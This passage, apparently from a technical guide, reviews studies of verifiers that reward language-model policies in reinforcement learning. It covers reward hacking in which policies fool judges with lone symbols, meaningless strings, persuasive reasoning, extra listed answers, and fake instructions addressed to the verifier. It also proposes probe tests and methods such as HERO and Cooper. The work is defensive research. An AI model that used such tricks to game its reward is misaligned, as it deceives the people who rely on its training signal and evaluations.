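Dropping undecided responses avoids that penalty but gives the policy an incentive to answer ambiguously, because a wrong answer gets −1 if the verifier rejects it and 0 if the verifier can't decide. When the policy can't solve a problem, training makes rejected responses less likely, so undecided ones can become more common. Developers who drop undecided responses should therefore track how many there are.

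Escalation sends undecided responses to a stronger judge or a person. If 20% of responses are undecided and each step has 1,024, as in the Tencent project described earlier, the stronger judge handles about 205 per step. By an extension of the cost rule, if escalation costs *e* and always gives the right verdict, it is worthwhile when both (1 − *p*)*c*_FP and *p c*_FN exceed *e*. If a false positive costs 4, a false negative costs 1 and escalation costs 0.2, the verifier should accept when *p* is above 0.95, reject when it is below 0.2 and escalate everything between.

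Escalation can't correct confident mistakes. In the example, sending the middle three bins to a perfect judge would remove 84 of the 160 errors, but the 76 in the outer bins would remain. The errors that the policy exploits are likely to be among these, since it gains most from answers that the verifier accepts with confidence. Some confident acceptances therefore need an independent check too.

### Binary or graded rewards

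A developer can use the probability as the reward instead of converting it to 1 or 0. Su and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B with three algorithms and two verifiers, both of which saw reference answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics and on college questions from many subjects.

| Verifier and algorithm | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, graded | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, graded |
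|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B, REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| Trained 7B, REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| Trained 7B, RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, REINFORCE | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, REINFORCE++ | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, RLOO | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |

Graded rewards made almost no difference in mathematics, probably because the verifiers were nearly certain of most verdicts. They helped in four of the six comparisons on other questions. But Qwen2.5-72B also evaluated the finished policies, and the smaller verifier had been trained on its verdicts. A policy that had learned to exploit Qwen2.5-72B's mistakes would score higher in this evaluation, so the gains of two to four points need confirmation from an independent evaluator.

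The quality of a reward signal matters more than whether it is graded. Su and colleagues replaced a binary text-matching rule with a word-overlap score, which lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability of correctness. Mathematics accuracy under REINFORCE dropped from 57.2% to 41.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.4%.

In theory, graded rewards work slightly better than a threshold if the verifier's errors are random. For the 1,000 verdicts above, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is 1.45 with graded rewards and 1.36 with a threshold of 0.6. By the signal-to-noise calculation used earlier, grading helps about as much as running 14% more rollouts. Kwok and colleagues reported a similar gain, about 1.1 times the sample efficiency, when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. Their verifier, which needs no reference answer, rates a solution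 on a scale of up to 20 levels and averages the levels, weighted by their token probabilities.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn meaningless differences into large updates. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, and the verifier gives seven of them 0.01 and the other 0.03. Binary rewards would provide no signal for this group, but with graded rewards, GRPO gives the 0.03 response an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does, reduces this to 0.0175. The same problem affects groups where every answer is correct, and the policy learns to prefer wording that gets 0.99 over wording that gets 0.97.

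Graded rewards also change how a policy could learn to exploit the verifier. Suppose a confident closing statement raises the score of a wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.6. A binary reward with a threshold of 0.8 would not change, but a graded reward would double, and the policy could keep increasing it in small steps until the score is close to 1. Under the binary reward, the policy has to produce a response that scores above the threshold by chance, but that response then receives the full reward.

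This matters most when the verifier reads the whole response. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning behind each answer raised the share of answers it passed from 63.8% to 93.6% on one dataset and lowered its agreement with the true labels from 54.6% to 41.2%. The judge apparently had no reference answer, and having one would have limited the effect, but the result indicates how much a policy could gain by writing persuasive reasoning. Giving the verifier only the extracted answer removes most of this opportunity. HERO, a method described later, limits it by combining graded scores with rule-based verdicts.

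For mathematics, where graded rewards have shown little benefit, a binary reward is the safer choice. The developer can still use the calibrated probability to set the threshold and to decide which answers a stronger judge should check.

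## How policies come to exploit a verifier, and how to test for it first

A verifier can score well on a test set and still train a policy badly, because the policy may find kinds of wrong answer that no labelled set contains.

### The judge with the better test scores

Huang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. Each step used eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems. One run used the Math-Verify rules alone, and the others each used a hybrid verifier that combined those rules with a different judge.

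One of these judges was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. A developer choosing by test scores would have picked the fine-tuned judge.

The table shows the benchmark scores of the resulting policies.

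| Verifier during training | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Rules and untuned 1.5B judge | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Rules and tuned 1.5B judge | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| Rules and xVerify-3B | not reported | 21.7 |

The averages come from each run's best checkpoint, so the 55.6 doesn't reflect what happened later. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a stronger judge, score responses to 1,000 training problems, and they used its scores as an audit reward. For about 450 steps, the audit reward stayed close to the training reward. Then the training reward jumped, the audit reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed.

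By then the policy was earning false rewards mostly by answering with a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters. In one published example, the judge filled in the missing content from the reference and then marked the answer as matching it. In another, the judge repeated the meaningless text and marked the answer as equivalent to the reference without comparing them.

The tuned judge also failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the rewards separated near step 400, and the policy averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone and 60.6 for rules with general-verifier. On general science questions, the rewards separated near step 200. That policy correctly answered 35.9% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 graduate-level questions, one question fewer than before training and 11 fewer than with rules alone. The policy trained with general-verifier correctly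 answered seven more than the one trained with rules alone, but on a test of this size that could be chance.

These runs don't establish that fine-tuning made the judge exploitable, because its prompt changed too. The untuned judge's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsensical ones, such as random strings. The tuned judge's prompt added the question but omitted that instruction, and random strings were one of the two things the policy learned to write. The omission can't be the whole explanation, since general-verifier apparently used the tuned judge's prompt too, and Huang and colleagues found no exploitation of that verifier. Running the tuned judge with the untuned judge's prompt would show how much the instruction mattered.

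The xVerify-3B run is their main evidence for preferring discriminative verifiers. Its training reward never exceeded the audit reward by more than 0.004, or about four answers in 1,000, and AIME accuracy was highest at the last reported checkpoint, step 550. This is encouraging, but it is a single run that went only 100 steps past the point where the tuned judge failed. xVerify also learned from a larger and more varied set of answers, so isolating the effect of written reasoning would require training two judges on the same data, one with reasoning and one without.

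### Did the policy exploit P1's judge?

Chen and colleagues added a model judge to the rule-based verifier used to train the 235-billion-parameter P1 model. They prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to compare each extracted answer with the reference and output a verdict. Over about 250 training steps, the policy's responses grew much longer than in the rules-only run, and its total score on five physics competitions fell behind.

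Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. They believe that the policy learned to exploit the judge's bias towards verbose or peculiar answers, and that wrong acceptances harm training far more than missed correct answers do. Their evidence for the first explanation is weak, because they report no audit reward for the run. Longer responses alone don't prove exploitation, because responses also lengthened in P1's main runs, which used only rules. Chen and colleagues interpret that lengthening as deeper reasoning. The judge received only the question, the extracted answer and the reference, so it could not have rewarded verbose working outside the answer box.

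The fall in validation scores is also hard to reconcile with exploitation. P1's validation scores seem to come from the rules combined with the same Qwen3-30B judge. If the policy had learned to fool that judge, its validation score should have risen, unless the trick worked only on the training problems.

Responses can lengthen without the policy exploiting the judge. If the judge accepted correct answers that the rules had missed on complicated problems, it would have rewarded the long solutions those problems need. The score could then have fallen if more responses reached the token limit before giving an answer.

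If the judge was too lenient from the start, that would explain the lower scores without any exploitation. By the earlier arithmetic for VerifierBench, a model from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B family accepted more than half of the disputed wrong answers in mathematics. Suppose a tenth of the answers that P1's rules rejected were correct, and the judge accepted all the correct ones and a third of the wrong ones. Three-quarters of the rewards it added would then have gone to wrong answers from the first step.

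The two projects differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results:

- **Policy:** Huang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter base model that had much to gain from extra correct rewards. P1 started from a strong reasoning model, which had less to gain and may have been better at finding weaknesses.
- **Judge:** P1's judge was a prompted general model that gave a direct verdict, while the untuned judge that worked for Huang and colleagues wrote out its reasoning. Avoiding written reasoning was therefore not enough to make P1's judge safe.
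- **Answers:** Physics answers include approximations and long expressions, so more wrong answers are close to the reference.
- **Length limit:** Huang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens. P1 allowed at least 48,000, which left much more room for growth.

Physicists or an independent judge could settle much of this by labeling a sample of the stored rollouts from several checkpoints of P1's two runs. If the original judge's false-positive rate was high at the start and stayed level, the judge was simply lenient. If the rate started low and rose, that would indicate exploitation. If it was low throughout, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in truncated responses.

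A control run could replace the judge with a procedure that accepts wrong answers at random, at the judge's initial false-positive rate, and still accepts the correct answers the judge would have recovered. If validation scores fell as far as they did with the judge, random errors could explain the result without exploitation. Researchers could then change one factor at a time to find out why the two projects differ, for example by training Qwen2.5-7B on P1's problems with P1's judge.

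### Training runs with a better measure of the truth

Two studies from 2026 measured exploitation more directly, though neither used reference answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) marked its responses against written criteria, and three frontier models from different companies then marked the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

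| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the reference models' scores had levelled off, which indicates exploitation. The share of new credits that were mistaken also rose, but that could partly reflect slower learning. If mistakes continued at a steady rate while real improvements became rarer, the mistakes would make up more of the new credits.

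The kinds of mistakes hardly changed during training. Among 53,447 false credits, 36% were for meeting only part of a requirement, 35% for content that was only implied or missing, and 29% for something related but not the same. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, in similar proportions. This consistency suggests that tests run before training may already reveal the weaknesses a policy will exploit. The share of rejected credits also rose by a similar amount when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy did not exploit the judge more in this setting.

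*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true reward of every rollout. The policy reads a set of access rules, decides whether they allow or block an action, and names the features of the situation that led to the decision. There are ten features and 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to check exactly which features matter. The true reward is high when the explanation names those features and no others.

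The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against deliberately flawed verifiers. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The policy's true reward started at 0.73. Where the table gives two final values, they come from separate runs.

| Training verifier | Selection error | Final true reward |
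|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Gives credit for relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks the decision only | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Uses Claude Haiku to identify the named features | 0.09 | 0.87 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name more of them. In one run of the second verifier, the average rose from about five features to almost nine, and the training reward came close to its maximum while the true reward fell. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the policy almost always got the decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

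Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers, which on average score explanations above their true value, are the most dangerous. They base this on the damage per unit of selection error, adjusted for the share of steps that had any learning signal. The final scores in the table support this conclusion less clearly, since random misreading did about as much harm as the two verifiers that the policy exploited. But a misreading rate of 15% per feature affects 80% of explanations.

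The direction of these effects replicated more consistently than their size. Training against the verifier in the second row lowered the policy's true reward by 0.22 in the original runs but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs with a second implementation, and the loss was clearly above zero in seven of the ten. In one comparison, the policy lost more when it started out stronger. A different model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost almost nothing when its starting score was 0.67 but lost 0.09 when better preparation had raised that score to 0.76. The Claude Haiku result comes from a single run, and the researchers measured its selection error on a different set of situations from the others.

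A verifier with a reference answer has a fixed target, so the error rates from these studies don't transfer to it. The kinds of mistake probably do:

- A verifier that looks for the reference anywhere in the answer and ignores the rest rewards a policy for listing several values, just as the flawed verifiers above rewarded it for naming extra features.
- Credit for meeting part of a requirement corresponds to accepting one root of an equation that has two.
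- Credit for implied content corresponds to supplying a unit or condition that the policy left out.
- Credit for something related corresponds to accepting a frequency where the reference is an angular frequency.

The rubric study also found that a good judge cannot make up for a bad specification. Even when the policy had been trained with the strong judge, frontier models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's response on 78% of medical prompts. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things, so the policy wrote longer answers with more factual errors. The equivalent flaw in an answer verifier is a specification with no rule for extra answers.

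### Probing verifiers with worthless answers

After the failed runs, Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with 13 classes of answers that no reasonable judge should accept. These included empty symbols, meaningless text, statements that the answer is correct, fake instructions to the verifier, and disguised characters. Each verifier judged one answer from each class for each of 471 DeepScaleR problems. The table gives the share of these answers that each verifier accepted.

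| Verifier | Average over 13 classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| **Mathematics models** | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| Untuned 1.5B judge | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| **Trained generative verifiers** | | |
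| Tuned 1.5B judge | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| **Trained discriminative verifiers** | | |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Larger models usually did better, but not always. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted far more worthless answers than the general 7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest verifier in the table, xVerify-0.5B, was the hardest to fool. Both discriminative verifiers come from the same project, so their training data may explain their robustness as much as their direct verdicts do.

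The probe did not predict which training runs would fail. The untuned judge accepted 24% of the empty symbols and 21% of the meaningless strings, compared with 30% and 11% for the tuned judge, yet the policy exploited only the tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned judge. This is hard to reconcile with the run with the tuned judge, where the same starting model learned to write a single symbol. A difference in prompts may be a better explanation. The probe paired each answer with its problem, so the untuned judge may have lacked the instruction to reject nonsense that it had during training. This possibility is another reason to test a verifier with the prompt it will have in training.

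Rule-based checkers need probing too. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. Ray ran each generated answer through a permissive checker and a strict one and looked for answers that only the permissive one accepted. The permissive mathematics checker took the first number in the response as the answer, and it accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference on these cases, and then tightening the numeric tolerance cut the rate to zero.

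Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them counts as an error depends on the specification. A checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones, but it failed to parse 24% of the cases, compared with 10% for Math-Verify. A third tool, which checks structured commands, rejected every bad input only because it could not parse any of them.

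In a further experiment, a simple search found an answer that fooled the permissive mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The search drew on a fixed pool of answers written to expose such bugs, and Ray did not train a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how soon a policy would find a rare weakness.

### A test to run before training

A developer can combine these methods into a test of the complete verifier, including answer extraction and any rules that run before the model. The test should pair the answers with real training problems, especially hard ones. The table gives illustrative limits, which no study has validated against training outcomes.

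| Class of answer | What to include | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No content | Empty answers, lone symbols, meaningless or repeated text | No acceptances in 3,000 |
| Malformed or off-topic | Cut-off answers, answers to other problems, claims of correctness, text addressed to the verifier | No acceptances in 3,000 |
| Several answers | The right value among wrong ones, or contradictory final answers | No acceptances in 1,000 |
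| Near misses | A wrong sign, factor, unit prefix or endpoint, a missing term, a value just outside the tolerance | At most 4 acceptances in 1,000 for each kind |
| Correct answers | Equivalent forms, unusual notation, correct rollouts | At least 95% accepted for each answer type |

If a verifier accepts none of 3,000 answers, the true acceptance rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If it accepts four of 1,000, the rate is below 1% with the same confidence. The last row is included because a verifier that rejected everything would pass all the others. If the specification allows several answers, the third row needs to match the specification.

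The limits are strictest for answers without content because a policy can write them for any problem without solving it. A near miss usually requires most of the solution. But a verifier may accept the same kind of near miss, such as a missing minus sign, on many problems, so each kind needs its own limit. An overall false-acceptance rate of 1% could come from one kind of mistake that the verifier nearly always accepts and many that it always rejects.

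The same applies to individual strings. Huang and colleagues chose at random from several strings in each class and reported the average. If one of six strings in a class always works and the others never do, the average is 17%, but a policy that finds the working string can fool the verifier every time. Developers should report the result for the worst string as well as the class average, and judge each answer several times if the verifier samples its output.

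Acceptance rates on hard problems matter most. The calculation given earlier for shared mistakes assumes that the policy learns to use a trick everywhere or nowhere. Under that assumption, a trick tends to spread if its acceptance rate exceeds the policy's average reward. The tuned judge accepted 30% of lone symbols in the probe, while the average reward in the comparable xVerify run was between 0.43 and 0.56, so the trick should die out. But a policy that used it only on problems it couldn't solve would give up almost no other reward, so even a low acceptance rate would raise its total reward.

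A fixed list of bad answers should then serve as the starting point for a search:

1. Collect real rollouts, preferably including some from later checkpoints of an earlier run, and add the answers from the table.
2. Alter them automatically, for example by changing a value, adding a second answer or inserting irrelevant text.
3. Run each altered answer through the verifier and through a strict checker, and keep those that only the verifier accepts.
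4. Have people label a sample of these disagreements, because strict checkers also reject many correct answers.
5. Alter the confirmed false positives again to find related ones, and group them by cause.
6. Fix each cause, then repeat the test on new problems and new alterations.

The developer can skip the strict checker for near misses that are wrong by construction, like those in Xin's audit. The final test should use new strings, because a repair may block only those the search found. It should also repeat the last row of the table, because repairs can make the verifier reject correct answers.

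### Why passing is not enough

A verifier that fails this test has a weakness that someone found with little effort, and successful training then depends on the policy not learning to exploit it. Failure does not prove that the run will collapse. The untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge failed the probe by a wide margin and still produced the best average score on DeepScaleR. But nobody could have known that in advance, and a run like those of Huang and colleagues takes 32 high-end processors about three days. Repairing and retesting a verifier takes much less computing, so it is sensible to require a pass before starting the run.

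Passing a test offers limited assurance because training samples far more answers than any test. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450. A trick that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would appear about 37 times in that period, and training reinforces it whenever it earns an above-average reward. A test of 10,000 answers would probably miss it.

The test also covers only the weaknesses that its designers thought of or their search could find. Huang and colleagues knew to try lone symbols and meaningless text because a policy had already exploited them. As the policy changes, it will write answers unlike any in the test, and a verifier that passed at the start may not have been trained on them. A short pilot run with an independent audit can expose some of these failures before the full run, but it would miss weaknesses that take hundreds of steps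 to emerge, as they did on DeepScaleR.

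## Keeping the decision boundary stable while the policy changes

A verifier that passes its tests before training can still fail later if someone changes it or if the policy starts to write different answers. Chen and colleagues asked for a decision boundary that stays reliable as the policy changes, but did not say how to check for one. A developer can check two things.

The verifier is consistent if each new version gives the same verdicts as the previous one on a fixed set of labelled answers, except where it corrects a mistake. Any change to the model, its prompt, the answer extraction or the software libraries creates a new version. The verifier's error rates are bounded if its false-positive and false-negative rates both stay below preset limits on fresh answers from each policy checkpoint.

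Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for checking individual verdicts, because corrections can hide new mistakes. Suppose a new version of the verifier, tested on a fixed set of 2,000 answers, corrects 30 verdicts and gets 12 wrong that were previously right. The net gain of 18 has a standard error of about √42, or 6.5, so the improvement is probably real. But if ten of the 12 new mistakes are rejections of correct answers written as intervals, the policy may stop earning rewards for intervals.

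### Why freezing the verifier is not enough

Even if a frozen verifier always gives the same verdict for the same input, its error rates can shift as the policy changes, because they are averages over the answers the policy writes.

Suppose a frozen verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers with a dropped minus sign and 2% of other wrong answers. If these sign errors make up 1% of the policy's wrong answers, the false-positive rate is 2.6%. If training raises their share to 30%, the rate becomes 19.4%. Recall can fall in the same way. A verifier that accepts 98% of correct numbers and 50% of correct formulas has 96% recall when 5% of the correct answers are formulas, but 79% when 40% are.

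Published figures for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM show how much its error rates depend on the answers it scores. In Gupta and Joshi's measurements, mentioned earlier, which used artificially corrupted wrong answers, it rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, ran it on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check. At a threshold where it rejected 38% of correct answers, it accepted 18% of wrong ones.

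Less evidence comes from training itself. Gupta and Joshi cite one case in which a fixed model that scored individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as reinforcement learning continued. They treat a similar decline in reference-based verifiers as a hypothesis, although the decimal-sum experiments described earlier produced such a decline with a deliberately flawed check.

### Rules first, then a model

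A hybrid verifier fixes part of the boundary, because the model can't overturn an answer that the rules accept. Let *R*₁ and *F*₁ be the rules' recall and false-positive rate. Among the answers that the rules reject, let *r* be the share of correct ones that the model accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. An answer passes if the rules accept it, or if they reject it and the model accepts it. The hybrid's rates are therefore

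$$R = R_1 + (1-R_1)\,r, \qquad F = F_1 + (1-F_1)\,f$$

Suppose the rules reject 14% of correct answers and accept 0.5% of wrong ones. If the model recovers 60% of the rejected correct answers, recall rises by 0.14 × 0.60, or 8.4 percentage points. If the model also accepts 5% of the wrong answers it checks, these add to the wrong answers the rules already accepted.

| | Rules alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
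| Recall | 86% | 94.4% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Precision when 40% of answers are correct | 99% | 92% |
| Precision when 5% of answers are correct | 90% | 48% |

At a base rate of about 37%, the model adds as many wrong acceptances as right ones, and on harder problems it adds more wrong ones than right ones. By the signal-to-noise calculation used earlier, 100 rollouts at a base rate of 40% are equivalent to about 77 exactly graded ones under the rules and 78 under the hybrid. At a base rate of 5%, they are equivalent to 76 under the rules but only 42 under the hybrid.

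A developer has to measure *r* and *f* on answers that the rules reject. The formula also shows that putting the rules first doesn't limit exploitation. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the model accepts 90% of the time, the hybrid's false-positive rate on those answers is at least 90%, however strict the rules are. Huang and colleagues' failed run used a hybrid of this kind.

TinyV, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier by Xu and colleagues, is a second stage of this kind. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised policy scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Huang and colleagues' hybrid took 25.7% longer, probably in part because its judge wrote out its reasoning. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so nobody can use the formula to predict how it would do on harder problems.

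The gain also depends on how developers use the model. Cai and colleagues had TinyV recheck only a random sample of the rejected answers in the experiment described earlier, where rechecking made three of four policies worse. Sampling saves computation, but the same correct answer then earns a reward in some rollouts and not in others. A much more accurate verifier also doesn't always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, yet it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

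### HERO: rules as a gate, with graded scores on each side

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, gives the model less authority. A rule-based verifier first divides the responses to a problem into accepted and rejected ones. AceMath-7B-RM, which does not see the reference answer, then ranks the responses within each of these two sets. Let *m* be its score for a response. HERO rescales the score within the set:

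$$s = \frac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}+\epsilon}$$

The best response in the set gets an *s* of nearly 1 and the worst gets 0. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rules reject}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if the rules accept}\end{cases}$$

With α and β both set to 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted responses receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A response cannot move from one range to the other by being more persuasive.

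The gap also preserves the rules' false negatives. In the coin example at the start, the rules accepted three answers of 1/2 and rejected the equally correct 0.5. If the reward model ranks 0.5 highest among the five rejected answers and places three others halfway, 0.5 gets a reward of 0.05 and an advantage of about −0.67. That is slightly above the −0.77 it got under the rules, but the update still pushes the policy away from that answer.

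HERO makes more difference when the rules accept every response or none, because it still ranks the responses when binary rewards provide no signal. Tao and colleagues also multiply each problem's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more.

The HERO paper uses GRPO, but its main account doesn't specify whether advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If they are, the problem weights cancel out, because every reward in a group has the same multiplier. Small differences among rejected responses also become full-sized advantages, so what the policy learns from problems it never solves depends entirely on the reward model. Without the division, the weights work as intended and those differences remain small. This is worth settling before adopting HERO, since it determines how much a policy could gain by fooling the reward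 model.

Tao and colleagues trained two policies on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell below gives the average score on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, then the average on two whose answers need a language model to judge.

| Policy and training problems | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
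| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO had the best average in every row. Its largest gain was on a set of 250 hard-to-check problems, where Qwen3-4B scored 73.2 with HERO and 61.0 with rules, a difference of about three standard errors. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. When trained on easily checked data, OctoThinker did slightly worse on the same 250 problems with HERO than with rules.

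Most of the benefit came from ranking rejected responses. On the same 250 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 62.2 with no ranking, 65.2 when only accepted responses were ranked, 68.4 when only rejected responses were ranked, and 73.2 when both were. Ranking rejected responses also carries the greatest risk of exploitation, because a wrong answer has to beat only other rejected answers. Tao and colleagues report final scores but not an audit reward over a long run, so these results do not show whether a policy would eventually learn to exploit the reward model.

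The size of the ranges matters too. On easily checked training data, widening the range from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the 250-problem set from 73.2 to 68.6. On mixed data, a range of 0.1 worked best, probably because the rules left more groups without any accepted response.

A related method, *VeriGate*, uses a model to score reasoning steps only when every rollout fails. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the reward for every response.

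### Cooper: updating the verifier beside the policy

Freezing a verifier gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the verifier throughout training instead.

They start with VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier that reads the question, the reference answer and the whole response, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. To train it, they collected 65,000 responses from 11 models on seven mathematics datasets, labelled each one with both Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, and kept the 58,700 on which the two labels agreed. VerifyRM was 89.4% accurate on the mathematics part of VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues), compared with 84.4% for the best xVerify model tested and 94.2% for Qwen3-4B, one of the two labellers.

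Each step of Cooper then works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and VerifyRM scores them.
2. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
3. For each problem, Cooper picks one response at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
4. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the result, the assistant tries again. The rewritten response is the negative example.
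5. VerifyRM trains on the pair, so that it scores the positive example higher. Cooper skips any problem for which it cannot build a pair.

If *z*₊ and *z*₋ are VerifyRM's scores for the two examples, before their conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, the loss in the last step is

$$-\ln\sigma(z_+ - z_-)$$

where σ is the same logistic function as in temperature scaling. The loss shrinks as the positive example's lead grows.

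The table shows the average accuracy of two small policies on five mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen verifier, but the five scores average 29.2.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
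| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen verifier, Qwen's training reward jumped to nearly 1 at about step 120 while its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Updating the verifier therefore prevented a collapse that occurred in both policies when it was frozen. But the rules also prevented the collapse, and Cooper's advantage over them was only half a point.

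Cooper avoided collapse, but the reason is less clear. Hong and colleagues argue that the verifier adapts as the policy changes, which makes it harder to exploit. Yet a wrong response that fools VerifyRM never becomes a negative example, because all the negatives are altered versions of responses that Math-Verify accepted. The updates may only have made VerifyRM more sensitive to the final answer. A useful control would give VerifyRM the same amount of extra training on pairs made from the initial policy's responses, then freeze it. If that run also avoided collapse, the benefit would come from better negatives rather than from continual updating. The paper also lacks a comparison with a rule-first hybrid that uses a frozen VerifyRM as its second stage.

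Cooper also has limited ways to recognise correct answers that the rules reject. On the VerifyBench mathematics answers, Math-Verify accepted only 345 of 549 correct responses. VerifyRM's initial training set excludes correct responses on which its two labellers disagreed, and the rules accept every positive example used during reinforcement learning. VerifyRM can recognise other forms of correct answer only by generalising from these examples.

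### Forgetting, label errors and a moving target

An updated verifier can lose abilities that its new training examples don't exercise. If the current policy produces mostly integer answers, weeks of updates on integers may make the verifier less accurate at judging intervals. Including older labelled examples in each update reduces this risk, and the fixed test set can be used to check whether accuracy has dropped.

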